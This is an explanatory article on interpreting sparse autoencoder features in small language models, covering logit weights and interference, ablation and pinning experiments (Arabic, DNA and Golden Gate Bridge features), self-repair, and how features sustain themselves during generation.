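The large central mode contains tens of thousands of small positive and negative weights. For example, an Arabic feature's logit weights for "kitchen" and "bicycle" will differ slightly, though the difference presumably serves no purpose. Bricken and colleagues suspect that most of these small weights are interference, meaning that the model might have a lower loss if they were all zero, but superposition makes that impossible.

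The dimensions of the model make this plausible. A feature's output is a direction in 128 dimensions, and each token's logit weight depends on how closely its column of the unembedding matrix lines up with that direction. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. If 50,000 token directions were random in 128 dimensions, a typical one would have a cosine similarity of about 0.09, positive or negative, with the feature's output, and the closest would reach about 0.35 by chance. The directions in a trained model aren't random, but there are far too many of them for a feature to be perpendicular to every unrelated token.

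Comparing the two transformers gives some evidence for this explanation. The activations of the Arabic feature and its counterpart, B/1/1334, correlate at 0.91, but their logit weights correlate at only 0.23. Both features promote Arabic tokens, but the rest of the vocabulary forms a nearly round cloud in a scatter plot of their logit weights. If the small weights encoded something useful about what follows Arabic text, they should be more similar across two models trained on the same data.

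Two features that promote the same tokens can have a correlation of only 0.23, because the correlation counts every token in the vocabulary equally. Suppose that the same 0.3% of tokens lie ten standard deviations above the rest in both models and that all other variation is independent noise. The correlation is then $0.3/1.3 \approx 0.23$.

The most extreme case Bricken and colleagues found is a pair of features for citations of the journal *PLOS ONE*, A/1/3949 and B/1/3321. Both fire on "pone" in references such as @pone.0082392, and occasionally on the abbreviations of two sister journals. Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights are negatively correlated. Both features promote the full stop that comes next, the only token with a large logit weight in either model. One token has almost no influence on a correlation over the whole vocabulary. In a vocabulary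 of 50,000, a single shared token 20 standard deviations above the rest would contribute less than 0.01, so chance patterns in the interference can determine the sign of the correlation.

These stray weights may do little harm. After "pone" in a citation, the rest of the model may already make nearly every other token very improbable. A stray weight that triples the probability of a token from one in a billion to three in a billion has no noticeable effect on the loss, so training does little to remove it.

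A better comparison would give more weight to the tokens that the features help to predict in practice. Removing every feature at every token and recording the change in the predictions would do this, but at great computational cost. Bricken and colleagues used a cheaper measure, the attribution score. If feature $i$ has activation $f_i(t_j)$ at token $t_j$, its score there is

$$a_{ij} = f_i(t_j)\; v_{i,\,t_{j+1}}$$

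where $t_{j+1}$ is the token that actually comes next in the text. For the *PLOS ONE* features this is almost always the activation on "pone" times the logit weight of the full stop, and the interference on other tokens hardly enters. Computing the score at a random sample of tokens gives a vector for each feature, and the correlation between two such vectors measures whether the features help with the same predictions.

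The score approximates a standard attribution method, activation times gradient. Differentiating the log-probability of the next token with respect to the feature's activation, with the layer-norm scale held fixed, gives

$$f_i\,\frac{\partial \ln p_{t_{j+1}}}{\partial f_i} = f_i\Big(v_{i,\,t_{j+1}} - \sum_k p_k\, v_{ik}\Big)$$

The attribution score leaves out the sum on the right, which is the feature's average effect on the tokens to which the model assigns high probability. Using the median as the zero point therefore affects the score, although it doesn't affect the probabilities.

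Across A/1 and B/1, pairs of features with similar activations tended to have similar attribution scores, so features that are active together in the two models also help to predict the same tokens. Some of this agreement follows from how the score is defined, since it multiplies a feature's activation by its logit weight for the next token. But if those logit weights had been random in sign and unrelated between the models, the scores would have been uncorrelated even for features with identical activations.

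Interference has since become its own research topic. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, describe it as a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to explaining how a model works in general. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) starts from the same difficulty, that superposition makes weights hard to read directly even though each weight gives the direct effect of one unit on another in every context.

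For the DNA feature, the gap in logit weight between the DNA tokens and the rest is better evidence of the feature's effect than the list of top tokens, because even a feature whose logit weights are all interference has a list of top tokens.

### From four features to thousands

The test in which Claude had to tell a feature's promoted tokens from random ones covers the SAE more broadly than these four favorable cases. Claude's average and median accuracy were both 74% for features. For neurons, the median was 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the average was 58%, so a minority of neurons probably have quite recognizable outputs.

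When Claude wrote the descriptions, it had seen each feature's most promoted and most suppressed tokens as well as the text that activates the feature. The researchers therefore left the ten most promoted tokens out of the test and used roughly the next fifty. This prevents Claude from recognizing tokens it has already seen, but a description that mentions DNA triplets may still have been influenced by the top ten. So the 74% probably overstates how well the activating text alone predicts the tokens a feature promotes.

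The test is also biased in the opposite direction, because it favors features that promote a broad class of tokens, such as the DNA feature, over features with a narrow but equally definite effect. The *PLOS ONE* feature promotes a single token, and every token ranked between 10 and 60 is there because of interference, so Claude would score close to 50% even with a perfect description of the feature.

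The human raters also considered each feature's outputs. They could give up to three of the readability scale's 14 points for promoted tokens that fit the interpretation. If some tokens didn't fit, raters could give a further point when a gap in logit weight separated them from those that did. The median score of 12 for A/1's features therefore partly reflects their logit weights, as well as the text that activates them.

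### The logit lens and earlier work on MLP layers

Logit weights are an application of an older technique, the logit lens. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) converted each of the vectors that GPT-2 passes between its layers into scores over the vocabulary, using the step that the model normally applies only at the end. The results often made sense as early guesses at the continuation. For the text "GPT-3, an aut", one intermediate guess was "oreceptor", which was later replaced by the correct "oregressive".

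This method isn't guaranteed to work. A model could perform the same computation while rotating the vector at every layer, which would make the intermediate scores meaningless. The post suggests that the residual stream prevents this because each layer adds to the existing vector, so there is little reason for the basis to change. It also warns that the vectors probably contain information that scores over tokens can't show.

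The logit lens in that post projects the model's whole state at one point onto the vocabulary. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) applies the same projection to a single MLP neuron's output. The paper splits a neuron's effect on a token into a static score, which depends only on the weights, and a dynamic coefficient, which is the neuron's activation on the current input. Their product is the change in the token's logit, as $v_{ik} f_i$ is for an SAE feature.

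To test whether the scores are meaningful, graduate students looked for patterns of at least four tokens among the 30 highest-scoring tokens of each sampled neuron in GPT-2 and a model trained on Wikipedia. The patterns covered 55% of the top tokens in the Wikipedia model and 37% in GPT-2, compared with 23% and 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. The difference is clear, but the results for random vectors also show how easily people find a theme in a list of tokens that has none. The DNA feature is well above this random baseline, since all of its top tokens fit one description that its activations had already suggested.

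Geva and colleagues also tested whether they could use the scores to predict a change in behavior. They picked ten GPT-2 neurons whose top tokens were words like "safe" and "thank" and held their activations at a fixed high value while the model continued prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. The share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the model's predictions on ordinary text became somewhat worse. They had chosen the neurons from the weights, so in this case reading the weights gave some information about what the model would write.

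In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, Bloom and Lin (2024) applied the technique to SAE features in the smallest version of GPT-2. A feature's logit weights again usually formed a bell curve with a few outliers, which were often related words. They found that a list of top tokens can make the class of tokens a feature promotes look narrower than it is. The top tokens of feature 89 were pairs of capital letters after a space, but the full distribution showed a shift for all-capitals tokens in general. They therefore used a statistical test that biologists use to find sets of related genes that rank unusually high in a list. Here it measures whether a set of tokens chosen beforehand, such as numbers or verbs ending in "-ing", ranks higher by logit weight than the rest of the vocabulary. For A/1/2937, the natural set would be every token made up only of the letters A, T, C and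 G, which would include CAT as well as AGT.

### Between a correlation and an intervention

Researchers disagree about whether a logit weight is causal or correlative evidence. A blog post by the research group EleutherAI about automatically describing features treats the top promoted tokens as capturing a feature's causal effects. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, call the same kind of projection correlative and use "causal" only for experiments that change a feature's activation and measure the effect on the output.

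In a one-layer model, a feature's logit weights describe part of the mechanism by which the model computes its output. Unlike a correlation with the text, they would vanish if the model stopped using the feature's direction. Calculating them predicts the result of changing the feature in a running model, but doesn't test that prediction. The prediction is weaker in a deeper model, because the feature also affects the output indirectly, through later layers. *Query Lens* extends the logit lens to some of these indirect effects.

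How the calculation handles layer norm also affects what it predicts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues apply the final layer norm to the feature's direction alone. This divides the direction by its own standard deviation, so the result can rank tokens but doesn't show how many logits a unit of activation adds. The EleutherAI post's version omits layer norm. The formula of Bricken and colleagues keeps a typical scale, which is necessary for a statement such as "activation 6 adds 3 to the logit".

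Even with a suitable formula, the logit weights might make a feature look more important than it is. Bricken and colleagues list three ways this could happen. One is that the weights are too small to have much effect. If the invented DNA feature had weights of 0.005 instead of 0.5, its histogram shape and top tokens would be the same, but an activation of 6 would raise the probability of DNA only from 0.10 to 0.103.

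The feature might also be active only where other parts of the model make the promoted tokens extremely improbable. If DNA tokens had a combined probability of one in a million, adding the full 3 logits would raise it to about 20 in a million. The logit weights can't show this, because they describe each feature separately, and the tokens' probability depends on everything else that is active at the time.

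Finally, the approximation of layer norm may be poor. If the residual stream's standard deviation in some context is twice the typical value, the feature adds 1.5 to each DNA logit instead of 3, and the combined probability of the DNA tokens rises from 0.10 to 0.33 instead of to 0.69. A large activation can cause this kind of error by itself. Suppose that, after subtracting the means, the feature's contribution to the stream is perpendicular to the rest of the stream and equally long. The standard deviation is then $\sqrt{2}$ times its value without the feature, so layer norm reduces the contribution to 71% of what the linear formula predicts and scales down the rest of the stream by the same factor.

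Bricken and colleagues don't believe any of these problems arises in practice for the features they studied, because experiments on the running model confirmed the effects they had predicted from the logit weights. In those experiments, they removed a feature's contribution or held the feature at a high value, and let the actual layer norm and all other features act on the result.

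## Switching a feature off or holding it on

Both kinds of experiment change the feature's activation while the text stays the same. If feature $i$ has activation $f_i$ at some token and a researcher wants it to be $c$ instead, the neuron activations $\mathbf{x}$ become

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (c - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Ablation sets $c$ to zero, which removes the feature's contribution. Pinning holds $c$ at a chosen value, usually a high one.

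### Ablation step by step

Bricken and colleagues ablated a feature as follows:

1. Run a whole passage through the model up to the MLP layer, which gives a vector $\mathbf{x}$ of neuron activations at each token.
2. Run the SAE's encoder on each $\mathbf{x}$ to find the feature's activation $f_i$ there.
3. Subtract $f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$ from $\mathbf{x}$ at every token. Where the feature is off, this changes nothing.
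4. Complete the run from the altered activations, with the model's real layer norm.
5. Compare the log-likelihood of each token in the passage with its value in the normal run.

Ablating the feature at a token where it is active changes the probability of the next token. In transformer A, nothing after the MLP layer moves information between positions, so ablating the feature at every token at once gives the same results as ablating it at one token per run. In a deeper model, later attention layers would carry a change at one token to the tokens after it.

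In terms of the logit weights $v_{ik}$, the change in the log-likelihood of the token $t$ that comes next is approximately

$$\ln p_t' - \ln p_t \approx -f_i v_{it} - \ln \sum_k p_k\, e^{-f_i v_{ik}}$$

where $p_k$ are the probabilities with the feature on. For the invented DNA feature at an activation of 6, ablation reverses the changes in loss worked out earlier: the log-likelihood of AGT falls by 1.9 and that of a full stop rises by 1.1, even though the feature has no logit weight on the full stop.

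Subtracting one feature's term from $\mathbf{x}$ leaves the rest of $\mathbf{x}$ unchanged, including the SAE's reconstruction error $\mathbf{e}$. Deleting the feature from the SAE's reconstruction and passing that to the model would also remove $\mathbf{e}$, so the measured effect would mix two changes. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes an equivalent but longer method, which is to encode the activations, set the chosen features to zero, decode, and add the original error back.

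Keeping the error $\mathbf{e}$ can make an ablation incomplete. The L1 penalty pushes activations towards zero, so the encoder tends to underestimate them, a problem known as shrinkage. If a feature's full contribution has strength 6 and the encoder gives 5, ablation removes only five sixths of it and the rest stays in $\mathbf{e}$.

### The Arabic and DNA ablations

In one short passage, the Arabic feature, A/1/3450, was active on every token. Ablating it lowered the probability of all the tokens in Arabic script and raised that of the full stop. Bricken and colleagues saw the same pattern in passages where the activation was about half as strong. The only tokens the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. The effects were larger where the feature was more active, as expected from the logit weights.

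The feature moves probability towards Arabic script even where an Arabic passage continues with something else, such as a full stop. Ablating it therefore doesn't make full stops harder to predict, as it would if the feature helped with whatever comes next. The feature reduces the model's accuracy at punctuation to some extent, but it presumably improves predictions on average because most of the tokens in these passages are Arabic.

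These results come from example passages in which coloured underlines mark the size and direction of each effect. They show what the feature does in typical cases, but an average over a large sample of Arabic text would be better evidence of how reliable these effects are.

The researchers describe one ablation of the DNA feature, A/1/2937, at the characters '- in 5'-TCT, which made the model worse at predicting the DNA that follows. This activation is therefore useful to the model, even though the proxy counts it as a mistake. Strictly, only the prediction of the first token after '- tests this activation, since later predictions depend on the feature's activations within the sequence.

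### Pinning the Arabic feature

To test the effect in the other direction, Bricken and colleagues gave the model the prefix 1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10, which even a very weak one-layer model should continue predictably. They then set feature A/1/3450 to its highest observed activation and sampled from the model again. The samples shifted towards Arabic script, consistent with the feature's interpretation.

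The prefix contains no Arabic, so it can't explain the change. The test also requires a large effect, because a feature that promoted Arabic tokens too weakly would leave the model counting. If Arabic tokens had a combined probability of one in a million after "10", for example, the feature would have to add about 13.8 to their logits to make them as likely as all other tokens together.

Holding the feature on addresses the worry that the logit weights are too small to matter, and it doesn't depend on the linear approximation of layer norm. However, it can't show whether the feature normally activates only where other parts of the model have already made Arabic tokens extremely improbable. The ablations do show this, because they measure the effect of the feature's natural activations in real Arabic text, with the rest of the model contributing as usual.

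### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues ran the best-known pinning experiment, using an SAE with about 34 million features that they had trained on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, including the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. When they held it at ten times its maximum activation, the model described itself as the bridge. Holding a feature for transit infrastructure at five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge in an answer where it otherwise would not have.

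The researchers used the formula above, with the residual stream in place of the neuron activations. They applied it at every token and left the reconstruction error unchanged. They had interpreted each feature only from inputs where it was active, and then held it at a fixed value on prompts where it was otherwise off, so the labels were not based on the effects of this intervention.

Researchers can also pin a feature below zero, although the encoder never produces negative values. In one experiment, they pinned a feature that is active on errors in computer code. When they pinned it high on correct code, the model produced an error message for a bug that wasn't there. When they pinned it at a large negative value on code with a bug, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug.

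### What was tested for which feature

The published evidence from interventions is more detailed for the Arabic feature than for the DNA feature:

| Test | Arabic feature (A/1/3450) | DNA feature (A/1/2937) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit weights | Full distribution, with a second mode of Arabic tokens | Top tokens, and a separate mode of DNA tokens |
| Ablation | Passages at two levels of activation | The effect at 5'- |
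| Pinning | Samples after the numbers 1 to 10 | No samples discussed |

Bricken and colleagues rely on logit weights to describe the DNA feature's downstream effect, and they mention ablation only to explain an odd activation. Their online visualisation includes ablation examples for every feature, and they say of pinned features in general that the generated text matched the interpretation. Pinning the DNA feature, A/1/2937, would therefore probably make transformer A write strings of nucleotide letters, but this is an inference from the logit weights and the Arabic result. The paper doesn't discuss such an experiment.

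### The argument from what the SAE never saw

Bricken and colleagues use the downstream effects to argue that the features belong to the model and are not just patterns in the data. The argument has five premises:

1. Neuron activations reflect the text as well as the model, so an SAE trained on them could find a pattern that comes from the text alone.
2. The weights after the neurons, $W_2$ and the unembedding, were not an input to the SAE's training.
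3. A feature's effect on the output depends on its direction and on those later weights.
4. The effects of the features fit the kinds of text on which they are active.
5. If the later weights had no systematic relation to the features' directions, this fit would be an extraordinary coincidence.

It follows that the model's later weights make use of the information along these directions.

The premises about training and about what determines a feature's effect are true by construction. The premise that the effects fit the activating text is empirical, and the logit weights, ablations and pinned samples all support it. The control with shuffled weights supports the last premise. Many of its features fired on a single token, but the human rater gave their promoted tokens a score of zero, so a feature with a recognisable input doesn't automatically have a recognisable output.

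The logit weights, ablations and pinned samples all depend on the same direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and the same later weights, so they are not independent evidence. In a one-layer model, the logit weights largely determine the results of the other two. Their agreement mostly shows that the linear approximation is good. The important finding is that the outputs match the text that activates the feature, which the SAE's training gave no direct reason to expect.

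This argument gives less support to the idea that the feature is a natural unit of the model. We can also get a direction in activation space without an SAE, by taking the average neuron activations in DNA sequences and subtracting the average over all text. With the layer-norm scale held fixed, multiplying this direction by the later weights gives the MLP layer's average extra contribution to each token's logit in DNA. If the layer helps to predict DNA, this direction will tend to promote DNA tokens too, and so will many directions close to it. The downstream effects show that the model uses information along the direction of A/1/2937, but a different SAE might divide the same contribution among several features.

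Repeating an ablation with a different SAE is one way to check its effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) does this for a network that encodes images. It ablates a feature from one SAE, then ablates its counterpart from an SAE trained on the same layer with another seed, and compares how the network's output changes. If the two changes are close, the effect doesn't depend on the random seed of one SAE. The match between A/1/2937 and B/1/3680 is a different kind of comparison, because the language models differ as well as the SAEs.

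### How much of the MLP layer the features recover

An ablation removes one feature and keeps the reconstruction error. The loss-recovered measure does the opposite: it keeps all the features and removes the error. If $L$ is the loss of the normal model, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the neuron activations, and $L_0$ the loss with the whole MLP layer set to zero, the share recovered is

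$$\frac{L_0 - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_0 - L}$$

A/1's reconstruction recovers 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to reducing the loss. For example, if the loss were 3.0 normally and 4.0 without the MLP layer, it would be 3.21 with the reconstruction. The largest SAE, A/5, has 131,072 features and recovers 94.5%.

Bricken and colleagues warn that these figures can be misleading. The baseline is poor, and in informal experiments they found that a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP layer reached similarly high percentages. An SAE can therefore recover most of the loss without capturing most of what the layer does. They also expect a long tail of rare features, so each further percentage point would take more features than the last. Features that nobody can interpret, or that still mix several things at low activations, also count fully toward the measure.

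The share of loss recovered depends very little on a feature as specialised as A/1/2937. If DNA makes up 0.1% of tokens and losing the feature raises the loss by 2 on each of them, the average loss rises by 0.002, and the share recovered in the example above falls from 79% to 78.8%. Bricken and colleagues think the 79% measures something real because ablating and pinning individual features has the expected effects.

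### When ablation gives the wrong impression

An ablation shows how a prediction would change if the feature's contribution were missing and everything else about the passage stayed the same. The size of the change depends on which other features are active. Suppose two features each add 3 to the logits of all Arabic tokens, raising their combined probability from 0.10 to 0.98. Ablating one feature lowers this probability to 0.69, which reduces the log-likelihood of an Arabic token by 0.35. Ablating both reduces the log-likelihood by 2.3, so testing each feature separately would make both look unimportant.

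A/1 has several features for Arabic script, so the ablations of A/1/3450 may understate how much the model relies on Arabic features as a group. This is less of a problem for A/1/2937, the only feature in A/1 devoted to DNA.

A drop in performance also may not be specific to the ablated features, since removing almost any large contribution may do some damage. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* tests sets of features that recur in tasks where a model learns from examples in its prompt. It controls for general damage by comparing them with random sets of the same size that are active about as often and as strongly. Ablating the recurring features lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and SAE design, by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, and the effects were larger than those of ablating the random sets. In the Arabic example, the contrast between tokens is also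 some evidence against general damage, which would be unlikely to harm the Arabic tokens and help the full stop.

Ablations are especially valuable in larger models because a feature's activation is a poor guide to its effect. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then ablated each active feature to measure how much that feature favoured "Sacramento" over "Albany". The features with the largest effects included ones for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals and the Los Angeles Lakers, but the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt and the California feature the 97th. Over this prompt and one other, the ablation effect had a correlation of 0.12 with activation and about 0.81 with attribution, which estimates the effect from a gradient.

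If a model has layers after the ablated feature, those layers can change their output in response. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. An ablation can therefore change the model's output by less than the ablated component's direct contribution.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much a model compensates for the loss of a single attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, then compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. For example, if the direct effect falls by 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for 0.3. They found this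 self-repair in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model predicted better without the head.

Transformer A has no layers after its MLP, but it does have a final layer norm, and Rushing and Nanda attribute a substantial part of self-repair, possibly 30%, to this step alone. Removing a component often makes the residual stream shorter, so layer norm divides by a smaller number and scales up everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, $u$ is the token's original logit (measured from the average logit) and $\Delta$ is the change in the component's direct effect, the logit changes by

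$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)u + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the component contributes 0.5, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the component then lowers the logit by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda examined one head at the tokens where its direct effect was largest, and the ratio was above 1 every time they replaced the head's output with zeros. Ablating an SAE feature also sets its contribution to zero, so the same thing could happen in transformer A. The rescaling would distort the size of the Arabic results more than their pattern, because it adds most to logits that are already high, whatever the token's script.

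Researchers also disagree about what the later layers are doing. Rushing and Nanda thought that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of it is opposition that was already present before the ablation. Suppose a component adds 2 to the logit of the right answer and a later neuron normally responds by subtracting 0.5. Ablating the component removes both effects, so the logit falls by 1.5 rather than 2, which looks like repair even though the neuron has only stopped subtracting.

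To test this, the researchers studied how four open models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons' signal in steps from its normal value to the value for the opposite verdict. For 68 of the 81 later components they tested, the contribution changed roughly in a straight line, whereas the contribution of a backup that switches on only after a loss should stay flat and then jump. Of these 68 components, 52 worked against the main neurons. Rescaling by the normalising step explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate for attention heads on ordinary text. The components came from a list of those that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for models in general.

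Ahmad and colleagues also point out that setting a component to zero can be a larger or smaller change depending on the prompt. Zero is a common value for an SAE feature, since most features are off on most text, but it may be unnatural in a particular passage. For example, near the end of a long DNA sequence, A/1/2937 is the only active feature in A/1. Removing it leaves only the SAE's fixed offset and error, a state the model would hardly ever produce while reading DNA.

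### When pinning gives the wrong impression

Pinning shows what a feature can do at a strength the researcher chooses, which may be more than it ever does in normal use. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* gives this as its reason for preferring ablation, which has no strength to tune. Bricken and colleagues kept the Arabic feature within its observed range. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues typically had to pin features beyond their observed range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because several related features are normally active together, while pinning raises only one. At around 100 times a feature's observed maximum, the model typically broke down and might repeat a single token indefinitely.

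Holding a feature at even ten times its maximum activation is a very large change. If a feature in a one-layer model multiplies the odds of its main tokens by 20 at its maximum, the linear approximation predicts a factor of $20^{10}$, about ten trillion, at ten times that level. A token with only a tenth of the main logit weight then gets as large a boost as the main tokens get at the feature's normal maximum. Such a small weight may be interference with no noticeable effect in ordinary text, so a feature held this high can appear to promote tokens that it normally barely affects.

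A feature's direction also overlaps with those of other features. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) argues that steering is therefore never perfectly targeted, and that steering a feature with many close neighbours in the decoder pushes the model along their directions too. Pinning one of several similar Arabic features might produce Arabic partly through the directions of the others.

Strong pinning also affects the rest of the residual stream. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that moving a Qwen model's residual stream by 1,000 units along a single feature's direction made the stream 1.57 times as long. The next normalising step then shrinks everything else to about 64% of its usual size, so the output may change because the other information has become weaker. The paper's experiments therefore include random directions at the same strength as a control. Weakening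 of the other information is a less plausible explanation for the Arabic feature's effect, because a random disturbance would be unlikely to produce a script so rare in the training data.

Pinning a feature can put the neurons into a state that no text could cause. The ReLU in transformer A's MLP layer never outputs a negative number, but the three largest coefficients in the direction of A/1/3450 are negative. Adding a large multiple of this direction after the numbers 1 to 10 will therefore push those three neurons below zero unless they were already strongly active. The effect is easy to calculate in this model because the next step is linear, but in a deeper model this state would pass through further non-linear layers and the result would be harder to interpret.

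Pinning can also miss a real effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a case in a small artificial model where a learned feature pointed in the opposite direction to its true counterpart. Turning the feature up pushed the output below zero, and a final ReLU then set it to zero, so the measured effect was exactly zero. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that some features hardly steer a model even though the text that activates them seems relevant.

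When the model chooses the first token after "10", the context contains only numbers, so the pinned feature is the only reason for it to produce Arabic. In longer samples, any Arabic token it produces becomes part of the input and can activate the other Arabic features without any intervention.

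## From the next token to later tokens

A feature can influence tokens beyond the next one in two ways. First, once the program samples a token that the feature promotes, that token becomes part of the input to every later prediction. Second, in a model with several layers, attention can carry the feature's contribution to later positions even if the text stays the same.

### The loop through generated text

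In transformer A, a feature can affect later tokens only through the text the model generates, because the single attention block comes before the MLP layer and nothing after that layer moves information between positions. Pinning the DNA feature, A/1/2937, at the fifth token of a fixed passage would change only the model's prediction for the sixth token.

When the model generates text, the sixth token isn't fixed, and a loop becomes possible:

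1. The feature is active at the current token and adds to the logits of AGT, GCC and similar tokens.
2. The program samples one of them, say AGT, and appends it to the text.
3. The model runs again. At the new position, attention combines the embedding of AGT with information from the preceding nucleotides, and the MLP neurons respond to the result.
4. These neuron activations contain the pattern that the feature's encoder detects, so the feature is active again and promotes another DNA token.

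The loop works only if the tokens that the feature's direction promotes also activate the feature in the current context. Bricken and colleagues give base64 as the simplest example. The smallest SAE they trained on transformer A, called A/0, has 512 features and only one for base64, A/0/45. This feature promotes tokens such as Qg and zA, which are plausible continuations of a base64 string and would keep the feature active. The DNA feature also promotes tokens that activate it, so it should sustain itself too, although the paper doesn't use it as an example.

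### How long a run lasts

Suppose that each matching token is followed by another with a constant probability $p$. The chance of at least $n$ further matching tokens is $p^n$, and adding these chances up gives the expected number:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} p^n = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The invented DNA feature raised the probability of a DNA token from 0.10 to 0.69. If it does so at every step, the expected number of further DNA tokens in a row rises from 0.11 to about 2.2, and the chance of at least five in a row rises from 0.001% to about 16%.

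The expression $p/(1-p)$ is also the odds of a matching token, so a feature that multiplies the odds by 20 at every step makes the expected run 20 times as long. The probability that the next token is DNA rises only about sevenfold. A feature can therefore affect generated text much more than it affects a single prediction.

In practice $p$ changes along the run. The real DNA feature can be off for the first few tokens of a sequence, when the context doesn't yet distinguish DNA from other text. If $p$ is 0.10 for the first two steps and 0.69 from then on, the expected number of further tokens is only 0.13, because most runs end before the feature comes on. Such a loop is better at continuing a sequence than at starting one. Pinning removes this obstacle by holding the feature on from the first step.

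The calculation assumes that the program samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, but many programs always take the single most probable token. In such a program, if the 0.69 is spread evenly over the 64 possible triplets, each has a probability of about 1.1%, so a full stop with a probability of 5% would end the run immediately.

A long run also isn't due to the feature alone. The preceding nucleotides remain in the context, and attention may promote more of them independently of the MLP layer. Measuring the feature's contribution would require generating many continuations with the feature ablated at every step and comparing their run lengths with those of normal continuations.

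### Assemblies of several features

A token promoted by one feature can also activate a different feature. Bricken and colleagues compare these systems of features to finite-state automata, abstract machines that move between a small number of states according to fixed rules. The active feature corresponds to the state, and the sampled token determines which feature becomes active next.

One pair of features in A/0 produces variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. Feature A/0/207 is active on the capitalized words and A/0/358 on the underscores, and the model alternates between them. The same arrangement is common in scripts whose characters the tokenizer splits in two. In Tamil, for example, most characters consist of a first token that roughly identifies the script and a second that identifies the character. One feature is active on the first token and promotes second tokens, and another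 is active on the second token and promotes first tokens.

The run-length calculation extends to such pairs. Suppose a first half is followed by a matching second half with probability 0.99, and a second half is followed by the start of another Tamil character with probability 0.69. The chance of completing another character is the product of these, about 0.68, and the expected number of further characters is about 2.2. If ablating the feature for first halves lowered the 0.99 to 0.5, the expected number would fall to about 0.5. The feature would therefore affect the length of the whole passage, even though it only helps to finish a character.

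The features for Chinese are arranged slightly differently, because many common characters have their own token while others are split across tokens. After either a complete character or the end of a split one, the next token can be a complete character or the first part of a split one. In A/0, a single feature is active on both complete characters and the ends of split ones. A second feature is active on first parts and promotes the tokens that complete them.

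Larger groups of features model whole formats. Four features in A/0 model simple HTML, the markup language of web pages, and could generate an opening tag, a line break with some tabs, and then another tag. One of them can also produce the token href, which introduces a link address, but the four features don't cover what follows it. Another group models chat logs, in which a nickname in angle brackets comes before each message. In A/4, a much larger SAE, a series of features seems to have memorised part of the phrase "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", which appears in many software licences. Each feature leads to the next until the phrase ends, so the series forms a chain rather than a loop.

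Bricken and colleagues stress that the model did not learn these features in order for them to work together, since its training did not include its own samples. The underscore feature is useful because capitals follow underscores in real code, whether or not the model would have written the underscore itself. The features connect during generation because the generated text resembles the training text. The researchers suggest that features that interact through generated tokens could adapt to one another in a model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for text it has generated.

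The assemblies are a plausible interpretation of which tokens each feature promotes and which tokens activate it. The sample strings illustrate what an assembly might generate, but not how often the model follows each path. The number of states depends on the size of the SAE. The single base64 feature in A/0 corresponds to three features in A/1, so the same behaviour looks like a simple loop in A/0 and a more complicated system in A/1.

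### When a feature promotes its own kind of text

Training favors features that promote whatever tends to come next. This is the same kind of text as before only if that kind usually lasts for many tokens, as DNA, Arabic and base64 do. Many other features are active at a particular point in a phrase, and what they promote is different from what activates them:

| Feature | Active on | Promotes | Effect on the next step |
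|---|---|---|---|
| A/1/2937 | DNA sequences | AGT, GCC and similar tokens | Probably active again |
| A/0/45 | Base64 strings | Qg, zA and similar tokens | Active again |
| A/1/2364 | Digits in base64 | Base64 tokens other than digits | Another base64 feature takes over |
| A/2/12310 | The start of COVID-19 | 19 | The word is complete |
| A/0/341 | "the" in mathematical text | "denominator", "latter" | Depends on the word |

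The feature for "the" in mathematical text, A/0/341, is an intermediate case. It promotes the words of a noun phrase, including nouns such as "denominator" and adjectives such as "latter". A noun usually completes the phrase, but an adjective still needs a noun after it, so the feature is most active on "the" and somewhat active on words like "special". By promoting adjectives, the feature can keep itself active for a step or two, until the noun arrives.

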